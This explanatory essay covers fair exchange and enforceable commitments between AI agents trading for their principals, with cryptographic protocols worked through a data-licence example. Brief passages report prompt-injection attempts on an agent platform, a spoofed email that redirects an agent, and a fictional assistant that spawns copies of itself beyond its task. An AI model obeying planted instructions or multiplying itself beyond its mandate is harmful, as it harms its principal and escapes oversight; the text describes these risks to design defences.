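# Enforceable Commitments and Accountable Messages Between AI Agents

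## What does it take for one AI agent to bind itself to another?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and acts through tools on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Agents with different principals have begun to buy data and services from one another, negotiate prices and delegate work. These dealings depend on promises between parties that have little reason to trust each other. Cryptographers have studied a version of this problem, called fair exchange, since the 1980s.

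Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this kind with real goods. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each and 100 dollars to spend. In the run whose trades were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and no person approved any of them. The deals held mainly because Anthropic had promised participants that they would get to carry out the trades, and colleagues then met in person to swap the goods. Agents acting for strangers would not have a common employer to support their deals in this way.

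Suppose a buyer's agent wants an exclusive licence to ten data files from a seller's agent. The licence is worth 150 dollars to the buyer and 60 to the seller, who could keep the files or license them to someone else. The agents settle on 100 dollars. Measured against no deal at all, the possible outcomes are these:

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | +50 | +40 |
| Buyer pays, seller keeps the licence | −100 | +100 |
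| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | +150 | −60 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Both agents gain from an honest trade, but each would gain more by accepting what the other provides and giving nothing in return. The seller would gain an extra 60 dollars this way, and the buyer an extra 100. Whichever agent moves first gives the other the chance to cheat.

Now the seller's agent writes that it will send the licence as soon as the money arrives. Nothing makes it keep its word once it has the money. If the two principals quarrel afterwards, the buyer has no way to prove to an outsider that the seller's agent made the promise, because the chat log is a text file that either side could have typed.

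To close the first gap, the agents need an enforceable commitment, which is a promise backed by something other than the promiser's goodwill that prevents, reverses or penalises a breach. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or disadvantageous. It calls a commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A successful bluff is therefore credible even though it binds nobody. To close the second gap, the agents need attributable messages, whose sender a third party can later verify.

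Either can exist without the other. Suppose the seller's agent signs its promise with a cryptographic key, takes the 100 dollars and goes silent. The buyer holds a message that anyone can verify, but if nobody can find the owner of the key, or the owner has no money within reach, the proof buys nothing. Suppose instead that the buyer's agent pays into a program that releases the money only against the right files, and that the agents did their haggling in an unsigned chat. The swap is now safe. But if the seller's agent wrote in that chat that the files contain no personal data, and they do, the buyer cannot prove who wrote it. (A vending machine enforces a sale in the same way and leaves no record of what anyone said.)

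### Signatures, hashes and escrow

Attribution starts with the digital signature. A party generates two linked numbers, a secret key that it keeps and a public key that it publishes. It computes a signature from the secret key and a message, and anyone can check that signature against the message and the public key. If even one digit of a price in the message is changed, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the secret key. A signature therefore ties a message to a key, but it doesn't establish who controls the key or whether the agent did what it signed. A signature also stays valid after the deal is over, so a signed "I agree" needs a deal number, or the other side can present it again for a different deal. For this reason, *Fair Exchange*, a 2003 survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, assumes that every protocol message carries a unique identifier.

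A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. The agents can therefore list ten fingerprints in their contract, and the buyer's agent can check each file against them on arrival. A match shows only that the file is the one in the contract, and its data may still be stale or invented. Pagnia and colleagues observe that the method suits a widely used software package but has problems when each copy carries its own serial number or watermark. They also observe that no formal check can verify a promise such as "high performance".

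A hash function H also gives a simple cryptographic commitment, though this is not much like a promise. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent must each name a price before seeing the other's. The buyer's agent chooses a price *v*, say 120 dollars, and a long random string *r*, then sends *c* = H(*r*, *v*). Later it reveals *r* and *v*, and the seller's agent recomputes the hash to check that it matches *c*. The scheme is hiding if *c* reveals nothing useful about *v*. This requires *r*, because without it the seller's agent could hash every whole-dollar price up to 200 and see which one matches. The scheme is binding if the buyer's agent cannot find a different pair that gives the same *c*, so it cannot later claim to have bid 90.

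The scheme fixes only a value, though. The buyer's agent can still refuse to open *c* if the bidding went badly, and it can still refuse to pay after opening *c*.

To bind an agent to an action, something has to control the asset or be able to punish a breach. This is usually a trusted third party that both sides rely on to follow the protocol, such as a company, a court, a blockchain program or secure hardware. In escrow, the third party holds an asset until stated conditions are met. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that holds assets and releases them by fixed rules. In the simplest use, described in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), one agent writes and deploys a program that will transfer a sum under certain conditions, and the other reads the code before relying on it. Such a program can use facts from outside the blockchain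 only if a reliable digital source supplies them. In the licence trade, a smart contract can count dollars and compare fingerprints, but it cannot check whether the seller has sold a second "exclusive" licence elsewhere.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead puts the controls around the agent, which runs inside an isolated program called the Airlock. Both parties can check the Airlock's code because it runs in a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates code and can prove to others what it ran. The agent can use a tool only if it supplies a valid, machine-checkable proof that the action keeps the contract. In the paper's worked example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent, and the Airlock holds 300 euros. The agency gets the money once its agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, and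 the family cannot then withhold the payment. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. Neither side has to trust the other or the agent, but both must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. For example, a booking tool that reported rooms no hotel had reserved would defeat the contract.

Work on fair exchange often assumes an asynchronous network, in which every message eventually arrives but may take any finite time. On such a network, a buyer's agent that has paid and heard nothing cannot tell whether the seller's agent has quit or its reply is still on the way. The buyer's agent can give up after a minute, but that limit is a guess, and some honest trades will fail because the reply arrives too late.

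### What counts as a fair exchange

In the set-up of Pagnia and colleagues, each of two parties starts with an item and a description of the item it wants in return. A verification function returns true only if an item matches its description. For each party the exchange ends in one of two states, success or abort. A fair exchange protocol meets three requirements:

- **Effectiveness.** If both parties follow the protocol, neither wants to abandon the exchange and both items match their descriptions, then each party ends up with the other's item and both end in success.
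- **Termination.** A party that follows the protocol eventually reaches success or abort.
- **Fairness.** If a party breaks the protocol, or an item does not match its description, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

Any two of these are easy to get without the third. Agents that always abort at once are fair to each other but never trade. If the buyer's agent pays first and stops waiting after an hour, honest trades mostly go through and every trade ends, but a dishonest seller can keep the 100 dollars without sending the licence. A third party could instead collect the money and the licence and forward them once it has both, with no way to cancel. This is effective, and neither side can get the other's item without giving up its own, but if the seller's agent never sends the licence, the buyer's money is stuck for good.

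Two small changes make the last arrangement meet all three requirements. Either side can withdraw while the third party is still waiting for an item, and the third party checks both items against their descriptions. Every trade still needs a third party, and Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other cannot get the same guarantee without one.

The fairness requirement in the list is strong fairness, which means the exchange itself ensures that an honest party never gives up its item without receiving the other party's. Weak fairness, which Pagnia and colleagues take from the cryptographer N. Asokan, allows that loss if the honest party can then prove to an outside arbiter, such as a court, that it followed the protocol. Weak fairness therefore depends on attributable messages, whereas a swap through escrow can be strongly fair even if neither agent signs anything.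 Weak fairness also depends on what proof the arbiter will accept, and in 2003 it was unclear in most countries what form such proof had to take to count as evidence in a lawsuit.

Pagnia and colleagues divide the range between strong and weak into seven levels. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the licence trade.

| Level | How an honest party gets fairness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F6 | Automatically, with no help from the other party | Escrow swaps money and licence, or returns both |
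| F5 | Automatically, once the other party cooperates, if need be under technical compulsion | The seller keeps its files with a hosting firm that releases them on the arbiter's signed order |
| F4 | Automatically, through compensation | A program pays the buyer out of the seller's deposit in place of the licence |
| F3 | Through an outside dispute, with no help from the other party | A bailiff collects the 100 dollars from a buyer who took the licence |
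| F2 | Through an outside dispute, once the other party cooperates | A court orders that buyer to pay, and the buyer reluctantly does |
| F1 | Through an outside dispute, by compensation | A court awards the buyer damages for a licence that never came |
| F0 | Not at all | The seller disappears with the money |

A lawsuit can thus sit at any of three levels, depending on who pays and in what form. Refunds are harder to classify. If a third party cancels the payment because the licence never came, both principals are back where they started, which is F6. If the seller keeps the money and the buyer receives a sum from another source, that is compensation, F4, and it is fair only if the buyer values the sum as highly as the missing item. This buyer values the item at 150 dollars, so a payment of 100 would leave it 50 short of what an honest trade would have brought. Compensation also allows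 a second fraud, in which a buyer who has the files claims they never arrived and collects compensation as well.

Even the cancelled payment reaches F6 only under certain conditions. The third party must be the only one able to cancel, because a buyer who could reverse its own payment would do so after the files arrived. Nobody can take the files back, since the buyer's agent may have kept a copy. The third party may be able to revoke the licence, but this does little unless the buyer has to show a valid licence to use the data.

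The scale ranks the means of restoring fairness, not how likely they are to work. Escrow with an operator who may abscond still counts as F6, so a buyer could sensibly prefer F4 with a deposit it can see.

### What changes when the parties are AI agents

These definitions apply to any kind of trading party. Pagnia and colleagues model a dishonest party as a process that may stop or send anything, which covers a misbehaving AI agent well enough. But the lower levels of the scale change in value when the parties are AI agents.

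An agent is easy to stop, copy and rename. Suppose the seller tries to make its agent trustworthy by training it always to deliver. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that commitments of this kind can fail because the user can shut the agent down. Hammond and colleagues write that agents may earn little trust by default, partly because a deployer can easily create or destroy them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a fictional story in which a home assistant, asked to speed up an internet connection, spawns seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. When federal investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised a routing in question. The paper distinguishes tying each action to a human principal from telling agents apart as lasting actors with their own goals. For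 the licence trade, the tie to a principal is more pressing, because a buyer seeking a 100-dollar refund has to find someone able to pay it.

Reputation is also weaker when agents can change their names cheaply. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that weighs the future income from its good name against a one-off gain from cheating and starting again. Cheating becomes more attractive as restarting gets cheaper and faster. The cost of restarting in the model includes more than the price of a new identity. An agent that has to win back its customers from nothing can lose a good deal even when the new name is free.

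Agents also act on what they read, including text written by people who want to hijack them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites a count of 506 attempts, successful or not, in 72 hours to plant instructions for passing agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Because of such attacks, even an honest principal cannot vouch for what its agent will do after it reads a web page, so a commitment has to hold whether the agent or its owner tries to break it. In the travel example of Ciliberto and colleagues, an email that claims to come from the visa office gives a new address for the passport, and the agent tries to send it there. The Airlock blocks the action without detecting the deception, because the address is not on the approved list.

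Enforcement also binds an agent to its mistakes. An agent that misreads its principal's wishes can lock money into a deal the principal never wanted, and the better the commitment device, the harder the money is to get out. One participant in the market that Anthropic ran found at the exchange that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, or sent it data, its own organisation cannot reverse the step alone. It has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the law, all of which move at human speed. A lawsuit over a 100-dollar licence would cost more than the licence, and an agent that made hundreds of such trades a day could accumulate claims that nobody would pursue. Levels F1 to F3 therefore offer little protection for small, frequent deals,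 which need F4 or above. For large deals, going to court is worth the trouble, and a person can review the deal before the agent commits. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring the principal's explicit approval for irreversible or high-value transactions, but Ciliberto and colleagues note that requiring it for every action would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

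## Why can two agents not swap binding signatures fairly on their own?

Suppose the two agents have agreed on the text of their licence contract but haven't signed it yet. A copy with the buyer's signature lets the seller demand 100 dollars, and a copy with the seller's signature lets the buyer demand the files. The agents want to swap signatures so that either both receive the other's signature or neither does. They must do this over a network connection, with no third party to help them.

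If the buyer's agent signs first, the seller's agent has the signature it wanted and can stop without sending its own. Exchanging the signatures piece by piece doesn't solve this. At the start neither agent can produce the other's signature, and at the end both can. But each message gives new information only to its recipient, so no single message can give both agents this ability at once. One of them gets it first. If the seller's agent gets it on receiving message 37, the buyer's agent still needs at least one more message, and the seller's agent no longer has a reason to send it.

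Even and Yacobi made this argument in 1980 for signatures on a contract, and Rabin made it independently in 1981 for the exchange of secrets. Torabi Dashti and Mauw quote both versions in a separate survey, also titled *Fair Exchange*, and point out that both depend on a dishonest party withholding the last message. Neither depends on a slow network, so guaranteed delivery times would only let the buyer's agent learn sooner that the seller's agent had quit.

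In a group where every pair has a direct and timely connection, fair exchange is possible if fewer than a third of the members are dishonest. For example, seven agents could exchange signatures fairly even if two of them cheated. The honest majority acts as a third party, and two agents on their own have no such majority.

In *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties*, Micali explains that an exchange is fair at the start, when neither party has anything, and at the end, when both have everything, but always passes through an unfair state in between. For example, a seller signs an offer for her house and hears nothing back. She can't safely sell to anyone else, because the buyer may still produce a countersigned copy. In the licence trade, a seller's agent that already had the buyer's signature could spend a week offering the files elsewhere for 120 dollars and countersign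 only if nobody took them.

Micali argues that a clause voiding the contract unless it is countersigned within 24 hours does not make the swap fair. The silent party can later claim to have sent the countersigned copy in time and accuse the other of pretending not to have received it. The sender would need a receipt to prove delivery, and swapping the copy for a receipt raises the same fair-exchange problem.

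Torabi Dashti and Mauw discuss a better draft, in which the seller signs a letter under which the buyer, by adding a signature, acquires the property and owes the price. The buyer cannot have one without the other, so the swap is fair. But the buyer can sign whenever it likes, and until then the seller of an exclusive licence cannot offer it to anyone else. The seller cannot end the exchange, so the letter provides fairness without guaranteeing termination.

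### A proof that needs no cheating

In 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner proved a different impossibility result, for two parties that never lie or deliberately withhold anything. The parties communicate over an asynchronous network, and either may crash permanently. Their programs are deterministic, so they make no random choices.

The proof is a reduction showing that a fair exchange protocol would also solve consensus, a problem that has no solution. In consensus, several processes must settle on a common value, 0 or 1. Every process that keeps running must decide, no two may decide differently, and both values must be possible outcomes (otherwise always choosing 0 would satisfy the other two conditions).

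1. Assume that two agents have a protocol with effectiveness, termination and strong fairness, and no third party.
2. Let each agent run it and then decide 1 if the exchange ends in success and 0 if it ends in abort.
3. Termination ensures that every agent that keeps running decides.
4. Strong fairness ensures that the decisions match, because one agent cannot end up with the other's item while the other ends up with nothing.
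5. Effectiveness makes 1 possible, since honest agents with the right items can complete the trade. A wrong item leads to abort, so 0 is possible too.
6. The agents have therefore reached consensus. But the FLP theorem of 1985, named after Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, rules out any deterministic method of doing so on an asynchronous network if even one process may crash. The protocol assumed in step 1 cannot exist.

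The impossibility of a fair swap follows mostly from the FLP theorem, whose main idea applies to the licence trade. Suppose the exchange could still end either way, and the outcome depends on which of two events comes next. If one event happens at the buyer's agent and the other at the seller's, their order makes no difference, because neither agent has yet heard about the other's event. So both events must happen at the same agent, say the buyer's. Suppose that agent then falls silent. The seller's agent has to finish without it, since the silence may mean a crash, and it must reach the same outcome whichever event came first, because it has heard about neither. If the buyer's agent was only slow, one of the two orders leaves the agents with different outcomes. No single event can therefore decide the outcome safely, and an unlucky series of delays can keep the exchange open for ever.

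The two results rest on different assumptions, and as Torabi Dashti and Mauw note, neither implies the other.

| | Even and Yacobi, 1980 | Pagnia and Gärtner, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | One party withholds a message on purpose | One party may crash |
| Network | Any, including one with guaranteed delivery times | Asynchronous |
| Protocol | Each item becomes computable at a definite message | Deterministic |
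| Source of the difficulty | Someone always gets the item first | Silence looks the same as delay |

The 1999 proof would not apply to a network with guaranteed delivery times, because an agent could then tell a crash from a delay, but a cheat could still withhold the last message. Even honest agents that never crash face a third obstacle. If the network can lose messages permanently, the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived, so neither agent can safely treat the deal as done. Resending overcomes ordinary losses, so most work on fair exchange assumes that messages eventually arrive.

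*Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) shows that some failure detectors, which give processes information about who has crashed, solve fair exchange but not consensus, and others do the reverse. So later writers' frequent summary of the 1999 result, that fair exchange is at least as hard as consensus, is too strong. The impossibility result still holds, because the reduction needs only a weak kind of consensus, in which a crash may push the decision to 0, and the FLP theorem already rules out even this weak kind.

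A third party provides a single place where the outcome becomes final. Pagnia and colleagues conjecture that on an asynchronous network it needs only permanent storage and the ability to answer every request eventually. *Implementation and Analysis of a Synchronisation Protocol for Fair Exchange* (Quixabeira, Teles-Borges and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the shared part is a public bulletin board that records only whether each side wants to go ahead or cancel. Each party's trusted hardware holds the other's item in locked form and releases it if the board shows that both sides want to go ahead. The board never receives the items or any information about what they are.

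### Settling for a small advantage

The last-message argument assumes that an agent either has the other's signature or cannot get it. Gradual release instead makes each signature easier to recover step by step. In a simple version, each agent encrypts its signature with an 80-bit key, sends the result and proves that it contains a valid signature. The agents then take turns revealing one bit of their keys, with a proof that each bit is genuine. An agent that quits is at most one bit ahead, so the other agent has at most twice as many keys left to try as the quitter.

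This is tolerable if the two agents have equal computing power. Suppose each can test 2⁴⁰ keys a second, about a trillion. If the buyer's agent quits with 59 bits still to find, it needs six days to try every remaining key, and the seller's agent, with 60 bits to find, needs twelve. In the last column of the table, the buyer's agent has 1,024 times as much computing power.

| Bits still unknown to seller / buyer | Seller's search | Buyer's search, equal power | Buyer's search, 1,024 times the power |
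|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 79 | 35,000 years | 17,000 years | 17 years |
| 70 / 69 | 34 years | 17 years | 6 days |
| 60 / 59 | 12 days | 6 days | 8.5 minutes |
| 50 / 49 | 17 minutes | 8.5 minutes | half a second |

The buyer, as the stronger agent, can quit after about ten bits, have the signed contract within a week and leave the seller with a 34-year search. A longer key only postpones this, because the seller's search takes 2,048 times as long as the buyer's at every stage. Equal computing power is a poor assumption for AI agents. One agent may run on a small company's server while the other's principal owns a data centre, and either could rent more machines for an afternoon without the other knowing.

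*A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts*, by Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, also has the parties exchange their commitments piece by piece, but each piece raises the probability that the contract will be enforced, so having more computing power no longer gives one party an advantage. In simplified form, the buyer's agent signs a statement that it accepts the contract with probability 1 percent. The seller's agent signs the same, the buyer's agent moves to 2 percent, and so on up to 100. If one agent quits, the other can take the quitter's latest statement to a judge. The judge draws a single random number between 0 and 100 for this contract and enforces any statement whose percentage is at least that high.

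Suppose the seller's agent quits when it holds a 60 percent statement from the buyer's agent, and the buyer's agent holds a 59 percent statement from the seller's. The judge will treat them differently only if the draw falls between 59 and 60, which has a 1 percent chance. With *r* rounds of equal steps, the chance is 1/*r*, so keeping it below 1 percent takes at least 101 rounds. The buyer then risks, on average, slightly less than $1 of its $100.

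The conference version, *A fair protocol for signing contracts*, sets a stricter standard. It requires that if one party has obtained the other's signature, the probability that the other party has obtained the first party's signature is close to 1. Equal steps can fall far short of this. Suppose an agent quits when it holds a 2 percent statement and the other agent holds a 1 percent statement. If the judge enforces the first statement, there is only an even chance that the second counts as well. To meet the standard, the steps have to grow in proportion to the current probability. If the agents begin at one in a million and raise the probability by 1 percent of its current value each time, the chance that the second statement counts when the first is enforced stays at about 99 percent after the opening step. Reaching certainty then takes 1,389 increases rather than 101.

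This scheme still has a judge, and the conference version states that contract signing cannot be fair without a trusted third party. Also, if the other side quits at 60 percent, an honest agent does not know whether it has a contract until the judge draws, and it can't safely deal with anyone else in the meantime.

Cleve proved in 1986 that some advantage always remains when two parties work alone, even if their protocol uses randomness. His theorem is about tossing a coin over a network, which two agents could do fairly if they had fair exchange. Each would commit to a random bit with a hash, they would open the two commitments in a fair swap, and the result would be heads if the bits matched. Without a fair swap, the agent that sees the result first can quit if the result is unfavorable.

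Cleve showed that in any coin-flipping protocol of *r* rounds, one side can shift the odds by at least 1/(8*r* + 2) by choosing when to quit. To see why, suppose each agent always has a fallback result ready in case the other quits. Before any message passes, the two fallbacks are independent and agree half the time. At the end they must always agree. The chance of agreement rises from one half to one over 2*r* messages, so at some message it must jump by at least 1/(4*r*), and an agent that quits around that point can exploit the jump. Getting the bias below 1 percent therefore takes at least 13 rounds, and below 0.1 percent at least 125, though a given protocol may need many more.

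### A 2023 claim to strong fairness

In *Two Party Fair Exchange* (2023), Dalton, Thomas and Cheung say they achieve a form of strong fairness without a third party. They argue that the known impossibility result covers only deterministic protocols and perfect security, so they use randomness and settle for security against parties with limited computing power.

Their protocol repeats a round that nearly always fails. It uses strong encryption, which would take 1,000 years to break, and weak encryption, which one chosen party could break in a month. Let that party be the buyer's agent. The ratio between the two times is 12,000, and a round goes like this:

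1. Each agent encrypts its signature with a fresh strong key and sends the result.
2. The seller's agent encrypts its strong key with a weak one. It hides this at a random position in a list of 12,000 entries and fills the rest with junk. The buyer's agent hides its own strong key, with no extra encryption, in a similar list.
3. Each agent draws one entry from the other's list, at the position it used in its own. It does this by oblivious transfer, a technique that lets it read one entry without revealing which, and without seeing the rest. The buyer's agent draws first.
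4. If the positions happen to match, a chance of 1 in 12,000, both have drawn the real entry. The seller's agent can open the buyer's signature at once, and should then send the weak key. If the positions differ, the seller's agent proves it by showing the junk it drew, and both start again with new keys.

If the seller's agent goes silent after step 3, the buyer's agent assumes the positions matched and spends a month breaking the weak encryption. The buyer's agent gains little by quitting early, because it needs a month to tell whether an entry is real or junk. Working through 12,000 entries would take 1,000 years, as long as breaking the strong encryption directly.

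The protocol works by changing what it means to receive an item. Under the paper's definition, an agent has a signature once it can feasibly compute it, and a month of searching counts as feasible. A cheating seller can therefore have the buyer's signature today while the buyer still has a month of computing to do, so one party still gets the other's signature first, as in the 1980 argument. For a 100-dollar licence, that month of computing could easily cost more than the deal is worth. The seller's agent can also quit after an ordinary failed round, leaving the buyer's agent to search for a month and find nothing.

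The protocol also assumes that everyone knows the computing power of the buyer's agent to within a factor of ten. If that agent secretly had 1,000 times the expected power, it could test an entry in 43 minutes and 12,000 entries in about a year. This is a milder form of the weakness in gradual release. Dalton and colleagues also assume that a cheat may stop sending data but never sends false data, and they say extra proofs could enforce this.

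The result is still subject to Cleve's bound. The buyer's agent can quit after its draw with a 1 in 12,000 chance of holding the real entry, and keeping that chance so small takes an average of 12,000 rounds. For a 99 percent chance of completing the trade, the agents must be prepared to run about 55,000 rounds. The paper acknowledges that the protocol may never be practical. The protocol leaks much less than bit-by-bit release does, but under a weaker definition of fairness, and the earlier theorems still hold. Two years later, Quixabeira and colleagues still treated a third party as necessary for strong fairness.

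### Parties with something to lose

All these proofs concern guarantees that hold whatever the other party does, even when it acts against its own interests. Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* that protocols often don't need guarantees this strong. They assume parties that will willingly harm others, but not if doing so would also harm themselves or their allies. In one example, three agents trade forever, and each pair uses the third as a go-between. A go-between could help one trader cheat the other, but the victim would then stop dealing with both. The cheat may be satisfied with what it took, but the go-between would lose a customer and gain nothing.

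Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a simpler case: a taxi passenger tears a 100-euro note in two and gives the driver half. The driver has to finish the journey to get the other half, and the passenger gains nothing by keeping it. Either could still hurt the other out of spite, so the exchange is not strictly fair, but most people would take the ride. The impossibility results do not rule out such deals, and deposits, reputation or repeated trade can support them between agents that have something to lose.

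## How does an optimistic protocol keep the third party out of most deals?

Agents whose principals are strangers may never trade again and have little reputation to lose, so they usually need a third party. The simplest kind is online, meaning it handles every swap, as an escrow service does. According to Micali, an online third party is expensive, because it has to run day and night with enough capacity for all the traffic, and it can become a bottleneck. He also notes that it is liable for anything it loses, so it has to archive proof of every transaction and carry insurance. Asokan (1998), in *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, adds that few organisations are trustworthy enough for the job, which makes each one likelier to become a bottleneck.

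Under an optimistic protocol, the agents trade directly and call in an arbiter only if one of them cheats, crashes or stops waiting. If one trade in a thousand went wrong, an arbiter covering a million trades a day would handle about a thousand of them. Calls should be rare, because the arbiter gives the victim exactly what the cheat held back, so cheating gains nothing. Micali suggests that the arbiter charge much as an insurer does, with a modest yearly fee and a further charge for each call.

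The arbiter knows nothing about the trade until an agent asks it for help. Before an agent gives up its own item, it therefore needs something from which the arbiter could produce the other agent's item. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) describes a protocol that provides this for common types of digital signature without changing their format, so a bank that already accepts signed payment orders would not have to change anything.

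In the licence trade, suppose the buyer's item is its signature on a payment order for 100 dollars, and the seller's item is its signature on a licence that names the buyer and lists the fingerprints of the ten files.

### From a signature to a secret number

The protocol first turns each signature into a single secret number and some public data that the other side can check. The method depends on the type of signature, and the Schnorr signature is a clear example.

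Everyone knows two large primes *p* and *q*, where *q* divides *p* − 1, and a number *g* whose powers repeat after *q* steps. All calculations with these powers keep only the remainder after division by *p*. The buyer's secret key is a random number *x*, and its public key is *h* = gˣ. Nobody knows a feasible way to get from *h* back to *x* when the primes are large enough. To sign a message *m*, the buyer's agent does the following:

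1. It picks a fresh random number *k* and computes *w* = gᵏ.
2. It computes *c* = H(*w*, *m*), where H is a hash function.
3. It computes *z* = *k* + *cx*, keeping the remainder after division by *q*.

The signature is the pair (*c*, *z*). Anyone can check it by computing gᶻ/hᶜ, which equals *w*, and seeing whether hashing the result with *m* gives *c*.

The check uses *z* only in the form gᶻ, so the buyer's agent can send *c* and *u* = gᶻ while keeping *z* secret. The seller's agent checks that *c* = H(*u*/hᶜ, *m*). If it later learns *z*, it has the complete signature.

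This example uses numbers far too small to be secure. Let *p* = 23, *q* = 11, *g* = 2 and *x* = 3, so *h* = 2³ = 8. The buyer's agent picks *k* = 5 and computes *w* = 2⁵ mod 23 = 9. Suppose hashing *w* with the message gives *c* = 4. The buyer's agent then computes *z* = (5 + 12) mod 11 = 6 and *u* = 2⁶ mod 23 = 18, and sends *u* and *c* to the seller's agent. The seller's agent computes 8⁴ mod 23 = 2, divides 18 by 2 to get 9, and confirms that hashing 9 with the message gives 4.

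On their own, *u* and *c* commit the buyer to nothing. Anyone can pick a *k*, compute *w* and *c* as above, and set *u* = *w* × hᶜ. The result passes the check even though its maker has no secret key and cannot find the matching *z*. This is why the buyer's agent can safely reveal the two numbers, since they give the seller's agent nothing that it could not have made itself. It is also why the seller's agent needs something more, namely assurance that the arbiter could supply *z*. (Adaptor signatures, which some later payment schemes use, also tie a signature to a hidden number.)

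### Encryption that the other side can check

If the buyer's agent used ordinary encryption to send *z* under the arbiter's public key, the seller's agent could not tell whether the ciphertext contained *z*. Verifiable encryption lets the seller's agent check, without learning *z*, that the arbiter could recover it from the ciphertext.

Asokan and colleagues do this with a series of spot checks. In each round:

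1. The buyer's agent picks a random number *a* and encrypts it for the arbiter. It sends a hash of the ciphertext together with gᵃ, which fixes both without showing them.
2. The seller's agent tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the buyer's agent reveals *a* and the randomness that went into the encryption. The seller's agent repeats the encryption and confirms that the hash matches.
4. On tails, the buyer's agent reveals the ciphertext and the sum *a* + *z*, but not *a*. The seller's agent divides g⁽ᵃ⁺ᶻ⁾ by *u*, which should give gᵃ, and confirms that this and the ciphertext match the hash.

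The seller's agent learns nothing useful about *z* from either result. On heads it sees a random number unrelated to *z*, and on tails that random number masks *z*. But the arbiter can decrypt *a* from the ciphertext in any tails round, and the seller's agent can then subtract *a* from the sum to get *z*. In the small example, *a* = 9 and the sum is 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Subtracting 9 from 4 gives −5, which is equivalent to 6 modulo 11, and 6 is *z*.

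A dishonest buyer could prepare a bad ciphertext and hope for tails, but heads would expose it. The arbiter needs only one good ciphertext from a tails round, so the buyer would have to guess every toss correctly. With 40 rounds, the chance of that is about one in a trillion. The rounds run in parallel, and the check takes about 4 kilobytes of data and fewer than 2,000 multiplications on each side. The agents can save messages by replacing the coin tosses with the output of a hash function. A dishonest buyer could then retry in private until the tosses came out right, so this version needs about 80 rounds.

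An agent that trades often could avoid the spot checks by preparing beforehand. In Asokan's version, the agent gives the arbiter a batch of random numbers. The arbiter encrypts each number and returns it with a signed certificate confirming that the arbiter can decrypt it. The agent then uses one certified number to mask *z* in each trade. This means less work at the time of the trade, but every agent has to deal with the arbiter beforehand.

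Each ciphertext also carries a label, which nobody can change or remove. The arbiter decrypts a ciphertext only for a request that matches its label. Without labels, a dishonest seller could have the arbiter decrypt the buyer's ciphertext and give nothing in return. The label on the buyer's ciphertext therefore contains the public value for the seller's signature, and the arbiter will decrypt the ciphertext only for someone who hands over the secret number corresponding to that value. The label also contains a tag for this deal, *f*(*r*), which the buyer's agent makes by applying a one-way function *f* to a random number *r*. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Everyone involved can see *f*(*r*), but only the buyer's agent knows *r*.

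### The exchange, message by message

The agents carry out the main exchange in six steps. The right-hand column shows what the sender can do if the next message is wrong or doesn't arrive.

| Step | What happens | If the reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer's agent sends *c* and the public value for its signature on the payment order | It walks away |
| 2 | The seller's agent checks them and sends the same data for its signature on the licence | It walks away |
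| 3 | The buyer's agent sends its secret number in verifiable encryption, labelled with the tag and the seller's public value | It asks the arbiter to abort |
| 4 | The seller's agent sends its own secret number in verifiable encryption, labelled with the tag | It asks the arbiter to resolve |
| 5 | The buyer's agent sends its secret number openly | It asks the arbiter to resolve |
| 6 | The seller's agent checks the number and sends its own | It already has the payment order |

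After step 2, neither agent has anything the arbiter could open, so either can leave freely. From step 3 on, the seller's agent holds a ciphertext that the arbiter can open, so the buyer's agent can no longer leave freely.

To abort, the buyer's agent sends the arbiter *r* and the seller's public value. The arbiter applies *f* to *r* and looks up the tag. Only the buyer's agent knows *r*, so nobody else, including the seller's agent, can cancel the deal.

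To resolve, the seller's agent sends the arbiter the buyer's ciphertext, the tag and its own secret number. The arbiter computes the public value from that number. If that value matches the label, the arbiter decrypts the ciphertext for the seller's agent and keeps the seller's number for the buyer's agent to collect.

The buyer's agent can also resolve by sending the seller's ciphertext and *r*. It doesn't have to send its own secret number, because the seller's agent already holds an encrypted copy and can ask the arbiter to decrypt it.

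The arbiter's answer depends on what it has already recorded under the deal's tag:

| Existing record | Buyer asks to abort | Buyer asks to resolve | Seller asks to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deal is off, arbiter records this | Buyer gets the licence, arbiter rules out any abort | Seller gets the payment order, arbiter stores the seller's number |
| Deal is off | Deal is off | Deal is off | Deal is off |
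| Buyer has resolved | Arbiter refuses | Buyer gets the licence | Seller gets the payment order |
| Seller has resolved | Buyer gets the licence | Buyer gets the licence | Seller gets the payment order |

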